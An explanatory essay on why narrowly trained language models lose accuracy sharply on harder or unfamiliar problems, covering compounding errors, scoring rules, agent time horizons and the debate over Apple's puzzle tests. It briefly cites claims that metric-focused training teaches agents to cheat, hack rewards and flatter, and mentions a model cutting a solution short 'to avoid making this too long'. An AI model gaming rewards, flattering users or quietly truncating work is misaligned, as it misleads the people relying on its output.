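# Brittleness and Sharp Performance Loss in Narrowly Optimised AI Models

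## The claim and the terms needed to test it

An AI model is brittle if it performs much worse after a change in the input that does not make the task harder for a competent solver. A related failure appears when problems require more steps. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested seven general-purpose models on arithmetic problems with increasing numbers of dependent steps. GPT-4o Mini, a small model from OpenAI, solved every problem with up to four steps and none with five or more. None of the seven models solved any problem with twelve steps.

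A popular explanation for such failures is that training causes them. In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) suspects that each round of training on a specific metric gives a model capabilities that "may in turn distort its performance in general", though he concedes that the models are too opaque for anyone to be sure. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar suggestion to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025, in *Ilya Sutskever*. He said reinforcement learning may leave models "a little too single-minded and narrowly focused", and compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and then has a worse career than a classmate who practised for 100. Press coverage added the claim that performance fails suddenly. Live Science's *Cutting-edge AI models from OpenAI and DeepSeek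 undergo 'complete collapse'* reported that reasoning models "undergo total collapse when tasks get too complex".

These remarks combine into a single claim that hard training on a narrow target makes a model fail suddenly on anything unfamiliar. Each part of this claim has to be tested separately, which requires defining some terms.

### How developers make a language model

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Billions of numbers called weights determine those probabilities, and training adjusts the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides model development into stages. In pretraining, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. This produces a base model with broad knowledge, which developers then refine for particular uses in post-training.

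Pretraining works by lowering a loss, a number that grows as the model's predictions get worse. For a text of T tokens the usual loss is

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. A token that the model rated at probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that it rated at 0.01 adds 4.6.

Post-training takes two main forms. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually keeps the same loss but swaps the data for example answers, so the model learns to imitate them. Reinforcement learning (RL) needs no example answer. The model produces its own answers, a scoring rule gives each one a number called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. In symbols, RL adjusts the weights to raise

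J = E[R(x, y)],

the average reward R over prompts x from the training tasks and the model's own answers y.

The reward can come from human preferences, often through a second model trained to predict them. It can also come from a program, and researchers call this a verifiable reward. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about failed training runs, gives a unit test and an exact-match check as examples. Developers rely heavily on verifiable rewards to build reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer. Either kind of reward may be an imperfect measure of what the designers want.

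A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which testers use to measure a model without changing its weights. In practice, benchmarks still influence training. Sutskever told Patel that developers take inspiration from benchmarks, probably without meaning to, when they decide which RL tasks to build. A high score then partly reflects how closely the training resembled the test.

### Narrowness, novelty and brittleness

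Narrow optimisation is training that raises a model's score on one task, subject or reward, rather than training on broad data. Training intensity is how far developers take this optimisation, measured by the number of steps or passes through the data, the learning rate, the size of the model, or the distance between the trained model and its starting point. Anyone who reports that "more training" did harm has to specify which of these increased.

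In-distribution test inputs come from the same source as the training data. Out-of-distribution inputs differ from that data in some stated way, which can be hard to see. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small language model from scratch on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles into order. The model solved 99.9% of randomly scrambled boards it had not seen before, but it failed on a board one move from completion and gave its opening mistakes a probability of over 97%. Random scrambling almost never yields an easy board (about one in three million lies within 20 moves of the solution), so the easiest puzzles were furthest from the training data. This is a clear case of brittleness because the change in the input made the task easier.

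Test inputs can be novel in at least four ways. Three of them appear in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), which turned ideas from linguistics into tests for neural networks. The fourth, a change of subject, corresponds to cross-domain generalisation in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of how language researchers test for generalisation. The examples below assume a model trained on short word problems about buying fruit.

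| Kind of novelty | Example of a test input | Term in the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | The same problem with "purchases" in place of "buys" | Substitutivity |
| Greater size or depth | Twenty purchases in a row where training had at most three | Productivity |
| New combination of known skills | A percentage of a total, after separate practice on percentages and totals | Systematicity |
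| New subject | A question about chemistry or contract law | Cross-domain generalisation |

Some cases don't fit neatly into one row of the table. For example, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) keeps the arithmetic of a problem fixed but moves the story from a zoo to a school. This changes the problem more than rewording it would, but less than switching to a new subject.

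Whether a failure counts as brittleness depends on how the new problem differs from familiar ones. Rewording a problem doesn't make it harder for a competent solver, so a large loss of accuracy on reworded problems counts as brittleness. A problem with twenty purchases is more work for anybody than one with three, so some loss is to be expected. A problem in a new subject may require facts that the model never had. Fesser, Zhang and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* that unfamiliar problems in mathematics often keep the structure of familiar ones, while an unfamiliar disease or species may work by a different mechanism.

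### Two curves that look alike

Let A(n, t) stand for a model's accuracy on problems of complexity n after training of intensity t. Complexity might be the number of steps in a calculation, and intensity the number of passes through the data.

Holding t fixed and varying n shows how the accuracy of one finished model changes as problems get harder. If accuracy drops from high to near zero over a short range of n, that range marks a complexity threshold, and the drop is an accuracy collapse. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this pattern on most of its tasks, where the model succeeds consistently on small problems but accuracy falls rapidly past a point that differs from task to task. To draw the curve, a tester needs one model and problems in graded sizes.

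Running the same test on a series of saved versions of a model, so that only t varies, shows how the model's performance changes during training. A sudden drop may be a training collapse, a breakdown during the run after which the outputs degrade and the run seldom recovers.

If accuracy drops sharply once problems exceed a certain length, a gradual change during training can look sudden. Suppose that extra training slowly lowers a model's complexity threshold from twelve steps to eight. A tester who uses only ten-step problems will see accuracy drop sharply when the threshold passes ten, and may report that training suddenly broke the model. A tester who uses only five-step problems will see no change. Distinguishing a gradual decline in the threshold from a sudden breakdown requires testing several problem sizes at several points in training.

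### Three premises

The popular claim contains three separate premises:

1. Narrow optimisation lowers performance on novel inputs.
2. The fall in performance with problem complexity is abrupt.
3. The fall in performance with training intensity is abrupt.

Premise 1 can hold even when the decline is gradual. Fesser and colleagues trained more than 100 models on biological tasks, including tracing how a genetic variant leads to disease. With more passes of SFT over the same DNA data, a small model's in-distribution accuracy rose from about 0.68 after one pass to 0.90 by the sixteenth. On molecular networks absent from the training data, accuracy peaked at around 0.73 after two to four passes and fell to about 0.68 by the thirty-second. That loss is real, but five points over some 28 passes is gradual. The result also depended on how training intensity was measured. When the same group used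 a single pass over larger datasets on a protein task, performance on unfamiliar species rose and then levelled off.

Premise 1 can also fail. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports RL on grade-school mathematics alone, followed by tests of general knowledge, science and code. Every trained version beat the untrained model's overall score of 53.5%, and one reached 56.6%. The smallest gain, under half a point, was well within the variation between runs, and one version lost about five points on a science test while gaining overall. Still, the overall scores do not support the idea that narrow training must harm performance elsewhere.

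Accuracy can fall abruptly as tasks grow more complex even in models that were not narrowly trained. The seven models that Patil and colleagues tested were all general instruction-tuned systems. When asked to add up many small products, all seven scored 100% with up to twelve products, but their accuracy collapsed somewhere between twenty and thirty. Not every model shows this drop. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), the accuracy of Google's Gemini 3.1 declined gently as logic problems grew longer, while OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 fell below 40% on the longest ones.

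Training on a reward can even move a sharp performance loss beyond the tested range, which is nearly the opposite of the popular claim. *How Well Do LLMs Perform on the Simplest Long-Chain Reasoning Tasks* (2026) compared models from the company DeepSeek on problems that require long chains of equivalences. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, degraded catastrophically as the problems grew. A version of DeepSeek-R1, the company's RL-trained reasoning model, kept its error below 1% at the largest sizes.

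A training run can break down on the task it is meant to improve, so Premise 3 requires neither a novel input nor a harder problem. Verma describes a search agent's training run in which entropy collapsed at step 30. Entropy here measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. When it nears zero, the model gives almost the same answer on every attempt, so RL has little variety to select from. Entropy is not a test score, so this example illustrates how a sudden performance loss might begin but does not measure one. In another of Verma's runs, the reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell, and anyone who watched only the reward would have missed the decline.

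### What would show that the training was to blame

A sharp performance loss in a narrowly trained model is weak evidence that the narrow training caused it. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested pairs of related models, with and without reasoning training, on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. Both models in each pair collapsed, though the reasoning model did so on harder puzzles. Someone who tested only the reasoning models could easily have blamed the RL. The 15-puzzle model could be misread in the same way. Before training, it played random and mostly illegal moves, so it had no skill at easy boards to lose. Its failure shows that narrow training can produce a brittle model, but not that narrow training can make a capable model worse.

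To test whether narrow training causes performance loss, researchers can apply it to one copy of a base model, leave another copy unchanged, and give both the same test. *TurtleAI* (2026) made this comparison for models trained to write programs that reproduce drawings. The fine-tuned models scored clearly lower than their base versions on general coding tests, which is direct evidence for premise 1 in that setting.

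Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately built a more extreme case. They used SFT to train a small Google model, Gemma 3 1B, to follow two patterns of behaviour in roughly equal measure. In one, the model answers multiple-choice questions labelled "Distribution: A" and refuses those labelled B. In the other, it does the opposite. After SFT, the model's accuracy was 0.40 under either label. The researchers then trained the model with RL on questions labelled A only. Accuracy under label A rose to 0.63, and accuracy on identical questions under label B fell to zero.

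The mathematics is short. Let wᵢ be the weight of pattern i in the mixture and rᵢ its average reward on the training questions. The average reward of the whole is J = Σ wᵢrᵢ. If the weights come from adjustable scores ηᵢ through wᵢ = exp(ηᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(ηⱼ), then training by gradient ascent changes each score at the rate

dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − J).

Patterns that receive more reward than average gain weight, until those with the highest reward hold all of it. Behaviour under label B is not in the equation, so training puts no pressure on the model to preserve it. The model still had the knowledge, since it answered the same questions under label A about as well as the original Gemma. Because the researchers planted the two patterns themselves, the experiment shows that such a loss is possible, but not how often ordinary training causes one.

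Even a clean before-and-after comparison cannot show whether a performance loss comes from narrow training or simply from more training, because the trained copy has had both. A third copy, trained for just as long on broad data, would separate the two effects. Pairs of commercial models rarely come close to this design. For instance, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 share a base model, but V3 had its own post-training, so comparing them means comparing two post-training methods, with no untouched control.

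Zhang and colleagues had more control because they pretrained their own small model, using arithmetic problems of two to ten operations. They then trained copies of it with RL on four ranges of difficulty, using the same number of samples for each. The base model scored near zero on problems of 15 to 20 operations, even with 128 attempts at each. RL on problems of 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the base model could do, raised its success on the 15-to-20-operation problems. RL on the range that pretraining had already covered made the model more reliable within that range but did not let it solve more problems there in 128 attempts.

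## What makes a drop in performance sharp

A model's accuracy can fall from high to near zero over a few problem sizes even when nothing abrupt happens inside the model. Suppose a solution takes n steps, the model gets each step right with probability p independently of the others, and a single mistake makes the answer wrong. The chance of a correct answer is then pⁿ, which becomes very small when n is large.

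### Compounding errors in the Tower of Hanoi

The Tower of Hanoi is one of the puzzles on which Shojaee and colleagues found collapses in performance. A player moves a stack of N disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. To move the largest disk, the player must first move the N − 1 disks above it to the spare peg, and then move them back on top of it afterwards. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so the shortest solution has 2ᴺ − 1 moves. The table gives the chance of a perfect solution for a model that gets each move right with probability 0.99.

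| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution | Natural logarithm of that chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | −0.31 |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | −0.63 |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | −1.28 |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | −2.56 |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% | −5.14 |

These chances fall sharply when plotted against the number of disks. The model solves most five-disk puzzles and almost no nine-disk ones. Adding a disk roughly squares the chance of success, because the model has to get through the smaller puzzle twice. Plotted against the number of moves, the same chances decay smoothly with a long tail, halving every 69 moves. If the vertical axis is also logarithmic, the points lie on a straight line that drops by about 0.01 per move. The model's reliability per move is the same at every puzzle size, including seven and eight disks.

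Making a model more reliable shifts its curve to the right and leaves the shape almost the same. Cutting the error rate per step from 1% to 0.1% moves the curve by a little over three disks. For any value of p, the number of steps must grow about 22-fold (ln 0.1 / ln 0.9) for success to fall from 90% to 10%, which takes four to five extra disks. This gives a rough check on published results. A constant error rate per step cannot explain GPT-4o Mini's fall from a perfect score at four steps to zero at five in the tests by Patil and colleagues, because if p⁴ is above 90%, p⁵ must be above 87%. Either the steps became much harder in the longer problems or the model failed in some other way.

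The same arithmetic shows how gradual damage from training can look sudden on long problems. If accuracy per move falls from 99.9% to 99%, success on eight-disk puzzles drops from 77% to 8%, but success on three-disk puzzles drops only from 99% to 93%.

### The accuracy law

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, propose a general version of this model for an ideal reasoning model. Their accuracy law is

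A = exp(−λκ),

where A is accuracy, κ is the number of basic steps in the shortest correct solution, and λ is a constant for each model. Log accuracy therefore falls in proportion to complexity. If every step succeeds independently with probability p, then λ = −ln p and the law is the same as pⁿ.

The derivation makes two main assumptions. Under monotonicity, a model is never more accurate on a more complex problem. Under compositionality, its accuracy on two independent problems posed together is the product of its accuracies on each, so 80% and 70% give 56%. Let g(n) be the negative log of the model's accuracy on problems of complexity n. Monotonicity implies that the model is equally accurate on equally complex problems, so g has a single value for each n. Joining m independent problems of complexity u gives g(mu) = m·g(u), if enough such problems exist. Applying this to a common multiple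 of any two complexities u and v gives g(u)/u = g(v)/v, and this shared ratio is λ.

Monotonicity is a strong assumption because solution length is a poor measure of difficulty. Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, points out that the Tower of Hanoi requires many moves but hardly any thought per move. Blocks World, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, has much shorter solutions but many more options per move. The law might therefore hold within a single puzzle but not when different puzzles are compared.

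Lawsen also objects to the argument that long answers must fail because errors compound. A model that gets 99.99% of tokens right has less than a 37% chance of writing 10,000 tokens without error, but this calculation assumes that the model cannot recognise its limits and adapt to them. If a model checks its work and repairs mistakes, its chance of a correct answer will fall more slowly with length than this calculation implies.

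Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested 11 reasoning models and found that accuracy fell fairly consistently as questions required more repetitions of the same operation. They wrote 40 question templates, each in 30 versions that required from one to 30 repetitions. The rank correlation between the number of repetitions and log accuracy lay between −0.87 and −0.98, where −1 means that accuracy fell with every added repetition. However, rank correlation measures only the order of the results, so a sudden drop could give as strong a correlation as an exponential decline.

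The results for compositionality were much worse. The group joined 250 pairs of mathematics problems from different subjects and compared each model's log accuracy on the joined problem with the law's prediction, which is the sum of its log accuracies on the two separate problems. The average gap was about half the size of the prediction for the best model and more than twice its size for the worst. Some of the gap is probably noise, because the group sampled only eight answers per question. In one example, DeepSeek-R1 scored 38% on a squaring question but 50% on a question that asked for a sum and then the squaring, so it did better on the whole task than on one of its parts.

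### All-or-nothing scoring

The formula pⁿ applies only when one mistake makes the whole answer count as wrong. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that scoring answers this way creates many apparent jumps in ability. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, had called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Both papers are about sudden gains, but the same mathematics applies to sudden losses.

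Suppose the average loss per token falls smoothly as models grow. The probability p of the right token, which is about exp(−loss), then rises smoothly towards 1. If an answer has L tokens and scoring requires an exact match, accuracy is roughly p to the power L. For long answers, accuracy stays near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then climbs steeply.

By contrast, token edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to correct the model's answer, is roughly L(1 − p), so it falls in proportion to the error rate. Counting errors would also remove the sharp drop from the Tower of Hanoi example. The expected number of wrong moves rises from 0.3 at five disks to 5 at nine, while the share of wrong moves stays at 1%.

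A scoring rule can create a jump even when the answer is a single choice. On a two-option question, a model that raises its probability for the right option from 0.49 to 0.51 goes from wrong to right. The Brier score, here the squared gap between that probability and 1, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the choice of metric can make a change in performance look sudden, using arithmetic answers from four sizes of GPT-3. On answers of four or five digits, performance improved suddenly under exact-match scoring but smoothly when the same outputs were scored by token edit distance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under exact-match or multiple-choice grading. The group also produced artificial jumps in image classifiers' scores by giving credit only when a network labelled several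 images correctly in a row.

Small test sets make the problem worse. A model with a true success rate of 0.6%, like the one in the nine-disk example, has about a 55% chance of failing all 100 attempts in a test, in which case a tester would report a success rate of zero. When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test problems, even the smallest GPT-3 model scored above chance.

This argument doesn't explain every jump, and Schaeffer and colleagues say that language models may still have real emergent abilities. Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists think the work does not fully dispel the idea of emergence. According to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others. For instance, training runs that differ only in their random seed can split into two groups, one with an ability and one without it. The average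 over many runs may then look gradual even though individual models differ sharply.

Strict scoring is also sometimes the right choice. A Tower of Hanoi answer with an illegal move doesn't solve the puzzle, so for someone who needs a complete solution, the sharp drop in performance as the number of moves grows is real, even if the model's accuracy per move is constant.

### Errors that lead to more errors

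Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether accuracy per step is constant. They gave models a dictionary that paired five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and the models had to answer without writing out any working. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per turn would not reach that point until turn 69.

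Sinha and colleagues found that models' accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on. To find out why, they rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy on turn 100. Even with an error-free record, models were often less accurate on turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that the growing length of the text caused some of the decline. Adding errors lowered accuracy further. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, and suggest that it arises because models learn in training to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with more.

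Even models with more than 200 billion weights, which were nearly perfect at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were correct, got worse as the share of errors in those answers rose. The accuracy of Qwen3 versions that reason before answering held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. RL may have made these models less likely to imitate the preceding text. They also worked out each new turn without referring to their earlier answers, which could also explain the result, and the experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

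However, self-conditioning cannot explain a cliff under strict scoring, because a run fails at its first mistake and every run still succeeding is therefore free of mistakes. The effect matters when scoring gives partial credit or when a model could otherwise recover from a mistake. Sinha and colleagues looked for similar patterns in failed runs on more realistic agent tests. They estimated that these patterns made up roughly 20% of failures on one test and 48% on another, but warn that judging individual steps in these tests is subjective.

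A model's horizon is the longest task that it completes with probability s. If its accuracy per step is a constant p, the horizon is about ln(s)/ln(p) steps, so small differences in p can produce large differences in horizon. In a version of the task where models added many numbers in a single turn, GPT-5 handled 2,176 numbers at 80% accuracy and Claude 4 Sonnet handled 432. Under the formula, those horizons correspond to accuracies of about 99.99% and 99.95% per step.

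### Half-lives for AI agents

AI agents carry out longer tasks, such as writing software, where steps are harder to count, so researchers often measure a task's length by the time a human would need. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the research organisation METR estimated each agent's 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time. Success on a task of length t is then

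S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the agent's half-life and equals its 50% horizon. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with even odds on a one-hour task has a 25% chance on a two-hour one.

With a constant hazard rate, an agent's 80% horizon should be about a third of its 50% horizon. METR's estimates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, or about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* reports 80% horizons across models that are four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, so success declines more gradually with task length than a constant hazard rate would predict. Ord later abandoned the constant rate and concluded, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that agents become less likely to fail as they progress. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reaches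 the opposite conclusion for agents that make business decisions, and advises companies to expect shorter horizons than simple compounding implies.

Curves of this kind cannot settle the disagreement, because they combine tasks of different difficulty. If half of all tasks had a half-life of 10 minutes and the other half 160 minutes, overall success would be 45% on 40-minute tasks and 36% on 80-minute tasks. If all tasks shared one constant hazard, success on the 80-minute tasks would be 45% squared, or 20%. The hazard would therefore seem to decline, although it is constant within every task. Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, goes further and proves that, for the two families of curve researchers usually fit, even a perfectly measured curve cannot rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

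*Task duration as a Bradley–Terry score* treats a task's length as a difficulty rating, like an opponent's rating in chess, and finds that this explains the data about as well as a chain of steps does, so the curves may not reflect such a chain. In the model's simplest form, the chance of success is h/(h + t), where h is again the 50% horizon and t is the task's length. The 80% horizon is then a quarter of the 50% horizon, and doubling the length of a task with a 50% chance of success lowers that chance to 33% instead of 25%.

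Zhao had the model Qwen3-8B work through chains of small calculations, each using the previous result. Every 24-step chain was also the first half of a 48-step chain. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short chains, but in only 573 of 800 at the long ones. With OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and chains of 48 and 96 steps, the gap was 31.5 percentage points. The same steps were harder in a longer task, mainly because the prompt contained longer lists of numbers. In the first experiment, the success rate over all 48 steps was about 50 percentage points lower than squaring the rate over the first 24 would predict. Accuracy can therefore fall much faster than pⁿ even if there is no single task size at which the model suddenly fails.

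### Telling a threshold from compounding

A tester can first measure accuracy per step, p, on short problems and plot pⁿ, the accuracy expected on a problem with n steps. If the results on longer problems follow that curve, compounding is enough to explain them. If they fall below it, the tester should measure accuracy per step again within the longer problems, as Zhao did. A sudden fall in that accuracy at one size would be evidence of a real threshold, while a slow decline would suggest that the steps gradually get harder.

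Partial credit helps here, but counting correct running totals would exaggerate the damage, because one early error makes every later total wrong. Sinha and colleagues instead count a step as correct if the model adds the right number to whatever total it had before.

The tested problem sizes also have to be close enough together. If each step succeeds with a constant probability of p = 0.99, one extra step lowers overall success by at most one percentage point. An extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi can lower it by 25 points because it doubles the number of moves. If a large drop remains when sizes rise one step at a time, compounding at a constant rate isn't the cause.

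A drop between two sizes may also be due to chance. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, who study how well agents keep track of a simulated world, look for strong evidence that success falls by more than 30 percentage points between neighbouring settings. They run 100 attempts at each setting and calculate

T = (p̂₁ − p̂₂ − 0.30) / √(p̃₁(1 − p̃₁)/n₁ + p̃₂(1 − p̃₂)/n₂).

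Here p̂₁ and p̂₂ are the observed success rates in the easier and the harder setting, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of attempts. The rates p̃₁ and p̃₂ are those that best fit the results while differing by exactly 0.30. At the chosen 1% significance level, T must exceed about 2.33. A drop from 73% to 27% would just pass, and one from 72% to 28% would not.

A 30-point drop rules out constant compounding only if the number of steps no more than roughly doubles between settings. If the harder setting needs r times as many steps, constant compounding turns a success rate S into Sʳ, so the largest possible drop is 25 points when r is 2 and 47 when r is 4. Song and Cai add a finer scan of sizes around the drop. They also compare the agent's record of the simulated world with its true state after every step, to see whether the agent lost track of the world before its first invalid move.

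## The 2025 puzzle experiments and the dispute over them

The 2025 headlines about reasoning models in "total collapse" came from one set of experiments at Apple. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee and colleagues avoided the usual mathematics benchmarks because models may have seen the answers in training. Models scored lower on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American school competition, than on the 2024 edition, although human contestants found the 2025 exam easier. The researchers instead used four puzzles whose rules stay the same as the puzzles get larger.

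| Puzzle | Task | Moves needed | Where reasoning models collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move n disks to another peg | 2ⁿ − 1 | From 7 or 8 disks (127 or 255 moves) |
| Checkers Jumping | Swap n red and n blue checkers along a line with one gap | (n + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry n actors and their n agents over a river | 11 for 3 pairs | 3 pairs |
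| Blocks World | Rebuild two stacks of blocks as one interleaved stack | Roughly proportional to n | By 30 blocks |

In River Crossing, an actor may not be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The boat holds two people when there are up to three actor-agent pairs, and three people when there are more.

Shojaee and colleagues collected 25 answers from each model at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens per answer. They replayed every move in a simulator. An answer counted as correct if it reached the goal through legal moves, even by a roundabout route, but a single illegal move made it wrong.

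The main comparison was between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its "thinking" mode, and between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3. On the smallest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On the largest, both kinds scored zero.

As the puzzles grew, the models wrote longer reasoning, but near the point of collapse the reasoning unexpectedly became shorter, even though most of it was far below the token limit. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Claude.

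When the prompt included pseudocode for solving the Tower of Hanoi or Checkers Jumping, the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. Shojaee and colleagues take this as a sign that the models struggle to carry out a solution as well as to find one. The Hanoi result supports that reading, since the recursive algorithm determines every move. The Checkers result is weaker support because its pseudocode describes a search that tries each possible move and backtracks from dead ends, so a model following it would still have had to find the solution.

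Claude also made its first Hanoi error before move 50 with 12 disks, but after more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks. The shortest 12-disk solution begins by moving the top 10 disks to the target peg, so its first 1,023 moves are the same as the shortest 10-disk solution. Claude therefore failed earlier on the same sequence of moves. If its error rate per move were constant, the first error would come at about the same place in both puzzles, on average. The result fits better with Zhao's finding that, in chains of arithmetic, the same steps become less reliable when they are part of a longer task.

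### What the matched pairs show about training

The models without reasoning training failed on smaller puzzles than the reasoning models did, which suggests that reasoning training did not cause the collapse. Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, which tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and the newer DeepSeek-V3.1 on the Tower of Hanoi with up to eight disks. The reasoning models outperformed the others but still collapsed.

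The easiest puzzles offer some support for the idea that reasoning training does harm. On these, Claude's workings often contained the right solution early on, then explored wrong ones at length. At sizes where every model failed, models without reasoning occasionally got further into a solution before their first mistake, although across all sizes the reasoning models got further on average.

However, the two pairs test different things. Claude 3.7 Sonnet uses the same weights whether or not it reasons at length before answering. If it does worse on easy puzzles with thinking switched on, the cause is the extra reasoning, not damage from training. DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 were trained differently, but V3 also had post-training of its own.

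Thinking models show a similar mix of gains and losses outside puzzles. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) reports that they beat ordinary instruction-tuned models on four of six benchmarks but lost to them on LogiQA2, a logic test. The difference there was in recovery from mistakes. When the researchers detected no failure in the reasoning, both kinds of model were right 96–99% of the time.

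### Whether the models ran out of room

In June 2025 Lawsen published the critique that set off most of the dispute, and credited the model Claude Opus with the bulk of the writing. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen as later admitting that the piece was meant as "obvious satire". Some of its objections were still sound, and other researchers took them up.

One objection is that long solutions may not fit within the output limit. Lawsen estimates ten tokens per Hanoi move, so 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000. A model limited to 64,000 tokens therefore cannot list the moves for 13 disks, however well it reasons. Shojaee and colleagues dropped every Hanoi puzzle above 12 disks from the later version of their paper.

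But the collapse came at eight or nine disks, and an eight-disk solution takes only about 2,550 tokens. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, also calculate a ceiling of about 13 disks. They mistakenly say that this matches the reported failures, although 13 disks need 32 times as many moves as eight. They add that the working can use 10,000 to 20,000 tokens on moderately complex puzzles, but a model solving eight disks would still have more than half its allowance left.

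Lawsen acknowledges the gap and suggests that models stop early by choice. In one replication posted on Twitter, a model cut off a Hanoi solution with a note that this was "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early may explain some failures on the longest puzzles. Shojaee and colleagues reply that on eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50. Shortening an answer would leave moves out, so it does not explain these wrong moves.

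The first version of Lawsen's critique had a stronger argument. Lawsen assumed that models write out the whole list of moves again at every step of their reasoning, which would use up 64,000 tokens at about seven disks, close to where performance collapsed. Lawsen withdrew the assumption after readers pointed out that models do not do this. Su and colleagues still repeat the formula based on it, although their own models never reached a limit of 30,000 tokens.

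Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, directly tested whether output length explains the failures on the Tower of Hanoi. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro produce a few moves at a time, with each new prompt starting from the last position reached, and ran ten trials at each size from three to ten disks. Gemini still failed consistently from about eight disks. When two copies of the model took turns, failures began at four disks, and most of the failed trials repeated cycles of legal moves. Output length cannot explain these failures, because no single answer was long.

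Su and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3.1 solve the puzzle one move at a time through a software tool, which blocked illegal moves and returned the new position. Both models' performance collapsed on smaller puzzles than when they wrote the whole solution at once. They often got stuck in loops, and with eight disks they repeated an earlier sequence of moves about 40% of the time when they returned to a position. Su and colleagues conclude that apparent reasoning is largely the execution of high-probability patterns. The experiment offers limited support for this conclusion because it did not test either model's reasoning counterpart in the interactive condition and ran each setting only once.

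Khan and colleagues separately object that small errors compound over long solutions, and that Apple did not compare its results with what compounding errors alone would produce. Shojaee and colleagues respond with runs of DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable token instead of sampling one at random. R1 collapsed at eight disks in these runs, whereas with random sampling it solved 18% of eight-disk puzzles and collapsed at nine. They infer that random sampling does not cause the collapse.

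This answers only part of the objection. A model can make mistakes without randomness, whenever its most probable token is wrong. Also, each size of the Tower of Hanoi is a single puzzle with a fixed starting position. At temperature zero, a model should give the same answer every time, so its accuracy at each size can only be 0% or 100%, and any drop must be sudden.

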